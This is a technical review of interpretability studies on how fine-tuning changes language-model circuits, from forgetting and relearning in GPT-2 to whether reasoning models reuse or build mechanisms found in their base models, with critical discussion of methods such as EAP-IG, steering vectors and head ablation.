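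Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of the old representations to random noise in the weight updates. With a learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt after t steps, but random pushes partly cancel and move it only by about η√t. Moving a given distance therefore takes time proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for noise. When the researchers varied the learning rate, the time for the networks' output to change scaled as 1/η, and the time for their internal representations to change scaled as 1/η². The old representations faded because nothing in the new training maintained them, and a pull towards the pretrained weights could preserve them.

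### Corrupting a circuit in GPT-2

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tested whether a circuit in GPT-2 small, an old language model with 144 attention heads, could recover from harmful training. They used sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the right answer is "Rebecca", the indirect object. They measured the model's score for Rebecca minus its score for Mark, which averaged 3.55 in the original model.

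Training on 6,360 correct sentences raised this difference to 11.56 after three epochs (passes through the data) and 26.83 after 100. Most of the increase came from the original circuit getting stronger. After three epochs, heads outside that circuit contributed only about 2.2 of the 11.56. One backup head also turned fully into a name mover, and its direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

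Chhabra and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the model on corrupted sentences. In one version, a random name replaced the last word, so that Mark gave flowers to "Stephanie". After three epochs, the model gave many names nearly the same score, with the right one only slightly higher. The name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name. The researchers traced the problem to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name but now steered them away from both names.

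In another version, Mark gave flowers to "Mark". After five epochs, the score difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now attended to Mark and raised his score. The negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's score, now lowered Mark's. The S-inhibition heads had almost no effect.

Training on the original sentences restored the model's performance in both cases. Chhabra and colleagues then found circuits that resembled the original one and had faithfulness of 95% and 96%. They saw a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 to complete "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17" with an earlier year. The probability of later years minus that of earlier ones fell to −97%, and three epochs of correct examples raised it to 94%.

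Chhabra and colleagues call this recovery "neuroplasticity" and describe the model as relearning its original mechanisms. But it is unclear how much of the circuit the corruption had destroyed. A name mover that now outputs "Mark" may still copy whatever name it attends to, in which case only its attention has changed. The researchers copied attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original, which impaired it. The reverse experiment would be more informative. If the original attention patterns made the corrupted model answer "Rebecca" again, we would know that its name movers can still copy names.

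### What fast relearning shows

Fast relearning suggests that a mechanism was there all along, because building one takes a lot of training. But the remaining weights could also be a good starting point for building a new one. Even if corruption had wiped out GPT-2's name movers, the model would still have heads that detect repeated words, as well as representations that distinguish names from other words. These could help a new name mover form quickly, perhaps in the same head, because the rest of the network already sends that head the right information.

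These explanations can be separated by giving the same retraining to a control network that never had the ability but is otherwise as similar as possible. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies this standard by comparing models meant to forget particular data with a model retrained from scratch without that data. Jain and colleagues had such a control for plot twists. Chhabra and colleagues report none, and it would be hard to make one because ordinary English is full of sentences in which names recur. Their retraining was also not especially fast, since it took as many epochs as the corruption had, and three epochs of the same data tripled the original model's score difference.

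Even with a control, relearning speed is a crude measure of whether an ability is gone, because a suppressed ability can also return slowly. In a single run, Luo and colleagues compared relearning with training from random weights. While the old representations were still intact, the network relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. It relearned the lowest level more slowly than the new network did, because training first had to undo the suppression.

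Very short retraining tests are also unreliable. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model to suppress a memorised secret and then retrained it on the secret. One edited model met the recovery threshold after one step, while the unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two.

### Forgotten facts in larger models

Arbitrary facts allow a simpler control, because researchers can retrain a model on some of the old facts and test it on the others. Learning where one invented person was born doesn't help a model infer where another was. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) used this control after a model's accuracy on old facts fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in 150 steps. The model recovered held-out facts, which indicated that the knowledge had survived. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) ran a similar test on Llama 3.2 3B. After various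 methods had made the model forget a set of facts, retraining it on 10% or 30% of them restored many of the others. This control doesn't work for counting or name copying, because a network that learns to count a's in some strings can count them in others.

The best evidence from a larger model comes from Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026). In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, on facts about invented people. The model's recall of 422 old facts dropped when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly. The fine-tuning data never included the old facts, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the drop.

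Palit and colleagues think early training pushes the representations of all facts in a common direction, towards the new answers, which hides the old facts but mostly preserves the differences between them. To test this, they took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and subtracted its strongest direction. This largely removed the drop in recall, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered by itself, but the same edit restored most of the old facts.

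The edit undoes part of fine-tuning, so some recovery is expected. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new facts. Fine-tuning had therefore hidden many of the old facts without erasing them, much as a wrapper hides an ability.

Recalling a fact is different from carrying out a procedure such as finding the indirect object, so the result may not extend to GPT-2's circuit. Researchers could test this by applying the same edit to the corrupted GPT-2. If it answered "Rebecca" again without retraining, much of the original circuit must have survived.

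## Arithmetic the base model could not do

Llama could track the contents of boxes before any arithmetic training, and GPT-2 could already name the indirect object. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that results from such tasks may not apply when a model starts out performing badly. GPT-2 gets about 98% of the indirect-object sentences right, so further training can do little except strengthen the existing mechanism. They instead chose mathematical tasks that small base models do poorly on, and concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mostly by changing the connections between components.

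### The tasks and the models

Most of the experiments used Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on each task and looked for the circuit for that task at the start and at ten checkpoints. They trained on 80% of the examples and used the rest to measure accuracy and find circuits. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 32.

| Task | Example | Before | After |
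|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract, numbers up to 100 | 7 + 12 = | 47% | 97% |
| Add or subtract, numbers up to 500 | the same, with larger numbers | 10% | 70% |
| Multiply or divide | 26 * 15 = | 40% | 96% |
| Continue a sequence | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 16% | 93% |
| Find the least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 19% | 93% |
| Evaluate a linear function | y = 5x + 201, y = 206, 211, 216, | 32% | 99% |

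They also ran the addition and subtraction experiment on GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. All three models are old and weak by current standards.

The base model was bad at these tasks, but it got nearly half of the easiest sums right. Some of the problems also have shortcuts. A model can answer the function question by adding 5 to the last number, without evaluating the function, and the least common multiple of 200 and 400 is 400, which is already in the prompt. Mechanisms for continuing patterns or copying numbers could therefore have been useful from the start.

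Two-step problems such as (61 − 45) * 45 are closer to something the base model could not do. It got 0.9% of them right, and fine-tuning with LoRA raised its accuracy to 65%. But Wang and colleagues used this task to study how the circuits for simpler tasks combine, rather than to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

### Scoring the edges

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is a refinement of attribution patching and is fast enough to repeat at each checkpoint. It compares a normal prompt with a corrupted one, in which a minus sign might replace a plus sign. The score of an edge E is

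ΔL(E) ≈ | (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · (1/m) · Σₖ ∇L(x) at eₖ |, for k = 1 to m

Here e_clean is the activation, a list of numbers, that passes along the edge on the normal prompt, and e_corr is the activation on the corrupted prompt. The method moves from the first to the second in m steps, and eₖ is the activation at step k. L(x) is the loss on prompt x, and its gradient ∇L(x) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in eₖ. The formula averages the m gradients, multiplies each number in the average by the matching number in the difference between the two activations, and adds up the results (the ᵀ marks this product). The vertical bars remove the sign, so an edge that works against the right answer can score as highly as one that supports it. Wang and colleagues used m = 5.

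The averaging matters when the loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from their values on the normal prompt. On that prompt the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so using that gradient alone would make every edge seem useless. Suppose the loss were e², and e went from 0 to 1. The loss would change by 1, but the gradient at the start is 0. The gradients at the five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Their average, 1.2, is a little too high but much closer to the true change than 0 is.

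Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit.

### Why edges change more than nodes

To measure how much a circuit changed during training, they defined a change rate:

Δ_S = (1/n) · Σₜ (Δsₜ→ₜ₊₁ / S₀) × 100%, for t = 0 to n − 1

S₀ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the initial circuit, Δsₜ→ₜ₊₁ is the number that changed between one checkpoint and the next, and n is the number of these steps.

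Suppose a circuit has 10 nodes and 40 edges. In the first step of training, it keeps every node but loses 20 edges and gains 20 others. If removals and additions both count as changes, the node change rate is 0/10 = 0% and the edge change rate is 40/40 = 100%. (Counting each replacement once would give 50%.) If the second step reverses these changes, the average rates over both steps are still 0% and 100%, even though the final circuit is identical to the first. Because the change rate counts the changes at each step, it can greatly overstate the difference between the first circuit and the last.

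In the three tasks that Wang and colleagues discuss most closely, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The changes became smaller as accuracy improved. Between the first and last circuits, the early layers hardly changed, and most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers. Edges also changed more than nodes in the two larger models and in runs where all the weights could change.

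When Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers where edges had changed most, accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the higher rank. The edge changes evidently mark layers where extra capacity helps, but this result doesn't establish what those layers compute.

The contrast between edges and nodes is less informative than it looks, because a node normally counts as part of a circuit as long as one of its edges does. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 80,581 edges between about 400 components in Pythia-1.4B. The top 5% would be about 4,000 edges, or ten for every component, and a component would drop out only if it lost all of its edges. Edges would therefore change faster than nodes even if training only reshuffled the edges near the cutoff.

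Keeping the same nodes is also weak evidence of continuity. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that performance on a task fell about as much when they disabled the attention heads and MLP layers in another task's circuit as when they disabled those in the task's own circuit. Even if the connections did change, training could have reused an old mechanism. For example, a head that used to copy numbers in dates might now copy them in sums.

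### Faithful circuits in a model that gets the answer wrong

Wang and colleagues found circuits with high faithfulness in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Before fine-tuning, faithfulness was about 78% for sums up to 100 and above 80% for the other four kinds of task. But faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, not whether its answers are right. Their score was based on KL divergence, but accuracy gives a simpler example. The base model got 18.3% of sums up to 300 right, so a circuit that got 15% right would be 82% faithful if measured by accuracy, even though both are wrong most of the time.

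A faithful circuit in a weak model therefore reproduces whatever the model does with the prompt, including its mistakes. It might contain heads that detect a sum and others that produce a number of plausible length. Comparing this circuit with the fine-tuned one mixes changes in the circuit's edges with changes in the model's behaviour. A fairer comparison would use only problems that the base model got right. There should be more than 400 of these among the 1,000 held-out sums up to 100.

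Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that the base model already had some organised way of handling arithmetic. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, extracted the circuit again and measured how many edges the old and new circuits shared. The base model's circuits were much more stable than those of a network with random weights. They present this as support for the extraction method, but it also weakens the argument that the fine-tuned circuit had no predecessor.

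### Different circuits from the same model

Bayat Makou and colleagues found with their copying task that edge lists can differ greatly without any training in between. They call such differences "phantom specialization" when the circuits still do the same thing. For each of their Pythia models, they took three fresh samples of each of five kinds of prompt. Four kinds used words from different frequency ranges, and the fifth mixed the ranges.

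In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same kind of prompt. Yet across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on a different sample was 0.99 to 1.02 times its accuracy on the sample used to find it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also examined edges that appeared for only one frequency range. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these edges to a core shared by all the circuits raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in that range and by 73 in the others. Across the models, the gain in the other ranges was 81% to 97% as large as the gain in the edges' own range. The researchers compare these edges to spandrels because they seem to be by-products of the search. In their two-rule control networks, by contrast, one rule's extra edges gave no benefit on the other rule.

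These circuits came from ACDC, and EAP-IG did much worse on the same task. In Pythia-1.4B, an EAP-IG circuit of the same size reached 2% accuracy, compared with 88% for ACDC, and one with five times as many edges reached only 60%. Wang and colleagues used different tasks and kept more edges than ACDC did, so their circuits may well be better. But a direct ablation test would be worth running before drawing strong conclusions from which edges EAP-IG selected.

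*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extreme example of two circuits for the same task in one model. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could name the indirect object when every edge outside it was set to zero, then searched again, penalizing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both scored 100%, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46.

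This doesn't prove that GPT-2 normally uses two separate mechanisms. Removing either circuit left the model at about 46% accuracy, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. Either the few shared edges matter a lot, or a circuit that works alone can fail when the rest of the network is running. A search over tens of thousands of edges may also find combinations that solve the task in a way the full model never does.

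### How far circuits move during fine-tuning

Several studies suggest that fine-tuning does change which parts of a model matter, even though some apparent differences are spurious. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through fine-tuning. They estimated each edge's effect on the output and added up the absolute changes in these effects, which avoids treating an edge as either in or out of the circuit. The effects changed more for tasks the model had not mastered, as Wang and colleagues would expect.

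But the edges also changed substantially for tasks the model could already do. One was choosing a pronoun to match a name, which the model got right more than 85% of the time before fine-tuning. The same happened in a test where accuracy started at 100%.

The researchers also measured stability by extracting circuits from two random fifths of the same data and comparing how they ranked the edges. Attention edges changed most during fine-tuning, but their rankings also agreed least between the two samples. The researchers interpret low stability as a sign that the model is still learning the task. It could equally mean that the method's estimates for attention edges are noisy, in which case some of the apparent change during fine-tuning is noise.

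Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict which components a mechanism would use after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B briefly on 1% of the data, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, and extrapolated the resulting changes in each component's importance. They compared this forecast with a fully fine-tuned model on four tasks, including identifying indirect objects. The base model's 50 most important components included only 18% to 24% of the fully fine-tuned model's top 50, while the forecast included 28% to 36% of them.

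The model has thousands of such components, so both figures are far above chance, but neither is high. The forecast was also more useful for training. On arithmetic problems, accuracy reached 100% when the forecast was used to decide which components got higher LoRA ranks, compared with 83.5% when those ranks went to the components that mattered in the base model and 76.4% when they were assigned at random. Ranking components by their importance in the base model became less useful as the arithmetic got harder, which supports the idea that learning a difficult task involves components that did not matter much before.

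However, the study does not show how much the top 50 components would differ between two fully fine-tuned copies of the model. If those copies also shared only about a quarter of them, the low overlap with the base model would reflect noise in the ranking more than the effect of training. Circuits built from the forecast came closer to the fine-tuned model's circuit in their outputs as well as their components, which is better evidence of real change.

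### Training a model to use a smaller circuit

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, found much more continuity by training models to concentrate an existing behaviour in fewer edges. Each round ranks the remaining edges, removes up to 30% of them and trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs using only the rest. The procedure keeps the cut only if accuracy stays within five percentage points of the starting level and performance on ordinary text barely drops. Otherwise, it restores the edges and tries a smaller cut.

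The experiments covered eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B, and four behaviours, including copying and naming the indirect object. The condensed circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models. The same search without training gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights.

Nearly all the edges that survived had mattered before. In the median case, the original model's circuit contained 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of the edges in a random set of the same size. The condensed circuit also gave the same answer as the original model on a median 96.5% of test examples.

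Part of this continuity is built into the method. The first round removes the edges that rank lowest in the original model, and the training rewards the adapter for matching that model's outputs. The models also already had these behaviours, so the result doesn't answer Wang and colleagues' objection. As Senthil Kumar acknowledges, the same edges could be carrying different information because the weights changed.

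But the experiment shows that a circuit can become much smaller without moving to new edges. Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar but weaker effect, roughly halving the size of the circuits. Some of the edges that disappear from a circuit after fine-tuning may therefore have been unnecessary for the old mechanism, which continues without them.

### What it would take to call a circuit the same or new

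The first requirement is to measure how much extracted circuits differ when the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues could extract several circuits from the base model and several from the fine-tuned one, using a fresh sample of sums each time. If two circuits from the base model shared only 40% of their edges, a 40% overlap between the base and fine-tuned models' circuits would not be evidence that training changed the circuit. They could also track the circuit for an unrelated task that the model had already mastered, to see how much fine-tuning changes a circuit's edges when it teaches nothing relevant to that circuit's task.

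Researchers would then need to swap the edges between models, as the entity-tracking study did with heads, and compare the results with swaps of random edge sets of the same size. They would have to ablate every edge outside the circuit, whereas many studies keep all the outputs of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. In the copying experiments, keeping those outputs made an incomplete circuit look 22 to 85 percentage points more accurate than it was.

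If the base circuit's edges supported most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, the fine-tuned circuit's new edge list would not be evidence of a new mechanism. If they did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the base circuit might lack edges that became necessary only later. The fine-tuned circuit might also do surprisingly well in the base model, as Goat's circuit did in Llama.

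Even a successful swap shows only that the same route is sufficient. To call the circuit the same, researchers would also need to show that it carries the same information. For example, they could take 27 + 15, replace the signal for 15 with the signal for 12 from another sum, and check whether the answer changes from 42 to 39. If the same heads carried this signal before and after fine-tuning, and the base model's activations also worked when inserted into the fine-tuned model, this would be strong evidence for a shared mechanism.

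To call the circuit new, researchers need evidence that the base model lacked the computation, which is harder to get than evidence that it lacked the edges. Suppose the fine-tuned model has heads that carry the 1 when it adds 7 and 5. Researchers would have to look for the same operation in the base model, especially in sums it gets right, and ablate several heads together in case one backs up another. Finding the operation in easy sums would suggest that fine-tuning strengthened it, and finding it only in another task, such as working out dates, would suggest that fine-tuning recruited it for addition. The best explanation is that fine-tuning built the mechanism only if these searches find nothing.

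## Reasoning models and the base models they came from

The models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on sums had to answer immediately. Reasoning models first write out their working, often at great length. Developers can make one from a base model with RL fine-tuning or with SFT-distillation from a stronger model. Either way, the new model does things that its base model rarely does, such as checking its results and backtracking, which means stopping partway through and trying another approach.

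Fine-tuning could have built these habits from scratch, or it could have taught the model to use something it already had. Several groups have compared the internals of base and reasoning models to find out which happened, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

### A signal for backtracking in the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on text from its much larger reasoning model, R1.

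Ward and colleagues had the distilled model work through 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. From the model's activations they computed a steering vector v as a difference of means:

v = average activation just before backtracking − average activation at similar positions in all the text

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) before backtracking and (1, 1) overall. Then v would be (2, 0). The subtraction removes what those moments share with the rest of the text and keeps what differs. The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its residual stream while it writes.

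The most effective vectors came from layer 10, at 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. That is usually around the start of the sentence before "Wait".

The researchers then ran the base model on the same text and computed a second vector from its activations. When they added this vector to the distilled model, it caused backtracking about as well as the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

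The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions would usually score close to 0. But we would expect some similarity when two closely related models read the same text, so the steering result is better evidence that the models share a representation.

The researchers also tried random noise, the average activation, and vectors for other kinds of step, such as deduction. These had weaker effects, though noise did make the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the scores of words like "wait" and "but", so later layers of the distilled model must process it further to produce backtracking.

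This fits the definition of repurposing, because a representation that existed before fine-tuning has a new effect on later computation. Its role in the base model is unknown. It might track something like doubt about the previous step, which would help a model predict text containing mistakes and corrections, but nobody has shown this. The direction is active through much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues conclude that they have found one part of the mechanism in one model.

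Their measure of backtracking was also crude, since it counted the words "wait" and "hmm". The researchers judged about 83% of the sentences it flagged to be real backtracking. Of the sentences flagged under strong steering, GPT-4o classified fewer than half as backtracking, so some of the extra "Waits" may not have led to a new approach. The count would also miss backtracking by a base model that wrote "That can't be right" and started again.

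Backtracking is not a very reliable sign of success either. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to annotate 15,282 responses from 15 models. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3% to 15% of the comparison models'. In language-only models, responses with self-correction were correct 12 percentage points more often than those without it, a much smaller difference than for some other behaviours. The gap was 27 points when the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B answered the same questions repeatedly, so self-correction may well help. But a distilled model would learn to backtrack even if backtracking didn't help, because the text it imitates is full of it.

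### A base model steered by a reasoning model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the broader idea that base models can already carry out the steps of good reasoning but don't do so at the right times. Their method, constructive model diffing, tries to rebuild the reasoning model's performance by adding a few simple parts to the base model, rather than listing the differences between the two models.

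A small sparse autoencoder first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into categories. This kind of network learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions. With only 5 to 15 directions available, each came to represent a broad kind of step, such as performing a calculation or breaking down a problem.

The researchers then ran the base model on text generated by the reasoning model and noted each token where the base model would have produced a different one. The autoencoder assigned each of these tokens to a category. For each category, the researchers trained one steering vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply the vectors, while the base model's weights stayed frozen.

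For each token, the resulting hybrid compares the base model's prediction with the reasoning model's. If they agree, the hybrid outputs that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model then generates the token.

One test problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model gets it wrong. The hybrid first arrives at 1, writes that this seems too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gives the correct answer, 17. The hybrid was steered on about 12% of its tokens.

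Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The experiments tested nine pairs of models on school word problems (GSM8K) and two sets of competition problems, including MATH500. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and the average recovery across all three problem sets. The RL-trained models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family.

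| Base model | Reasoning model | Further training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27% | 36% | 37% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39% | 55% | 59% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 64% | 76% | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 61% | 82% | 96% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT-distillation | 67% | 68% | 93% | −2% |
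| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | SFT-distillation | 32% | 33% | 94% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | SFT-distillation | 63% | 70% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | SFT-distillation | 61% | 66% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 61% | 66% | 98% | 20% |

Recovery averaged about 76% for the RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues give an average of 11% for the distilled models, but this figure matches the data only if QwQ-32B is counted among them. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

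Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas SFT-distillation also changes the mechanisms or adds new ones. This conclusion is more qualified than the paper's title. The abstract of the first version, posted in October 2025, said that reasoning models in general mainly learn when to use existing mechanisms.

### What the 76% includes

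Steering can only add a vector to the base model's activations, so the base model's own weights must do most of the computation that follows. The learned vectors also matter. In tests on two of the RL pairs, replacing them with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The best distilled pairs recovered about as little with the right categories, so their 20% is weak evidence that the base model had the mechanisms those models use.

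Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues told the reasoning models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but gave the base model and the hybrid only the question. They did this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors. With the same instruction, the base model might have closed part of the gap without the vectors. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), most of the improvement from short RL runs came from better formatting, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

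Recovery also varied with the difficulty of the test, which the average doesn't show. For the two larger RL models, the hybrid recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on school word problems but only 49% to 60% on competition problems, so much of their improvement from RL on hard problems remains unexplained. The smallest RL model has the highest recovery, but RL had improved its MATH500 score by only nine percentage points.

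### Other explanations for the contrast

The base model's size, strength and family can't explain the whole contrast. Three of the reasoning models came from Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 61% on MATH500, and all three reached 96% to 98%. Yet recovery was 68% for the RL-trained model and 20% for each of the other two. The comparison at 1.5B is less useful because the distilled model, unlike the RL model, came from a version of Qwen with extra mathematical training.

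The training data is harder to rule out. All four RL models used the same recipe, and all four distilled models imitated R1, so the contrast may partly reflect these particular recipes. R1's text also seems less natural for the base model. At 32B, the hybrid needed steering on about 23% of its tokens with the distilled model and 12% with the RL model. A dozen vectors might fail to reproduce an unfamiliar writing style even if the base model could carry out every reasoning step. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could reflect the limits of their vectors.

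QwQ-32B was trained with SFT followed by RL, and its recovery was the same as the distilled model's. This result doesn't settle the question, because RL may have left in place either mechanisms that SFT built or a style that SFT taught.

A better experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same problems, one by RL and the other by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the first copy's correct answers. If recovery was high for both, the source of the text would matter more than the training method. If it was high only for the RL copy, the case that SFT changes a model's mechanisms would be much stronger.

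### An old representation with a new reader

Ward and colleagues found that a distilled model reuses a representation from its base model, while Venhoff and colleagues found that distillation adds something new. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version, and the hybrid recovered nothing for that pair.

The results are compatible, because the experiments steered different models. Ward and colleagues' vector caused backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues steered only the base model. We would expect both results if the base model represents the right information but has nothing that responds to it by backtracking.

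A single neuron in a later MLP layer shows how this could happen. The neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the stream contains 4v, where v is the backtracking direction. If the neuron's weights w are at right angles to v, then w · v = 0 and 4v adds nothing to the neuron's input. Now suppose fine-tuning leaves this representation unchanged but changes the weights so that w · v = 0.5. The neuron then receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from the same signal and can act as a new mechanism that makes "Wait" more likely.

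In that case, fine-tuning repurposed the representation and built the mechanism that responds to it. One behaviour can therefore depend on both reused and newly built parts.

One could test this by joining the first ten layers of the base model to the remaining layers of the distilled one. If the combined model backtracked in the right places, the base model's early layers would already supply what the new mechanism needs. The reverse combination should not backtrack. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the base model has a mechanism for backtracking that one vector at one layer failed to trigger.

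### New heads, or new members of a circuit

In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025, revised 2026), Park, Jeong and Kang report that training for reasoning produces "novel, functionally specialized attention heads". They used a form of edge attribution patching to find one circuit in a baseline model and another in a model with further training. They call a head emergent if it belongs only to the second circuit.

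Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of heads in a transformer, so a "novel" head is one newly included in the circuit for a task. In the base model, that head may have had the same function but fallen just below the cutoff (strengthening), had a different function (recruitment), or had none (new construction). Comparing the two lists of heads can't distinguish these cases.

The lists may also differ for reasons unrelated to training. Park and colleagues built each model's circuit from the kind of opening that model tends to write. For a baseline model this might be "To determine the molecular", and for a reasoning model "Okay, so I have this problem". Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits changed with word frequency alone, so a different opening could easily produce a circuit with different heads.

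Studies sometimes compare a reasoning model with a model it wasn't trained from. DeepSeek built its distilled 1.5B model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Park and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a different model fine-tuned from the same base. Some of the "emergent" heads could therefore be ones that the base model already used but that instruction tuning made less important in the Instruct model.

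Park and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by setting the outputs of 5 to 10 of them to zero in the distilled models. They did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved in two American mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and the easier AMC.

| Heads disabled | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
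|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Baseline heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is about one problem, and the larger model's rise from 40.0 to 53.3 is four. The larger model's AIME score rose whichever set of heads was disabled, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. On AMC, disabling the baseline heads hurt the smaller model more than disabling the emergent ones. The strongest evidence that the emergent heads matter came from AIME 2025, where disabling them lowered the smaller model's score from 26.6 to 16.6, or three problems.

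Setting a head's output to zero is also a drastic intervention. In a pilot test, Park and colleagues replaced the outputs with averages, and accuracy on AMC fell from about 60% to about 50% for both emergent and baseline heads. They kept zero ablation for the main tests because using averages did not separate the two groups well. But the pilot result could equally mean that there was little difference between the groups.

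Park and colleagues also fine-tuned the Instruct model themselves, which allows a direct comparison before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning steadily added heads to the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most of them stayed. Disabling about ten of these heads often reduced scores almost to zero, so the fine-tuned model depends on them. But disabling the trivia heads had a similar effect in the distilled 1.5B model, so this result doesn't show that the added heads are specifically for reasoning.

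GRPO, a form of RL that compares several answers to the same question and favours the better ones, added fewer heads than SFT. Many of them dropped out as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude, in agreement with Venhoff and colleagues, that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways. However, Park and colleagues' main SFT run used a learning rate 40 times that of their main GRPO run, and in Jain and colleagues' networks the learning rate strongly affected whether old mechanisms survived. The contrast was also weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO eventually added many heads too.

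One result suggests that some of the emergent heads already had a role before training. Park and colleagues took heads that joined the circuit after 100 steps of GRPO and halved their output in the baseline model. The model's AIME score fell from 13.3 to 3.3, or from four problems to one, while its score on another mathematics test rose from 56 to 63. These are small numbers, but halving the output of heads that did nothing before training should have had no effect.

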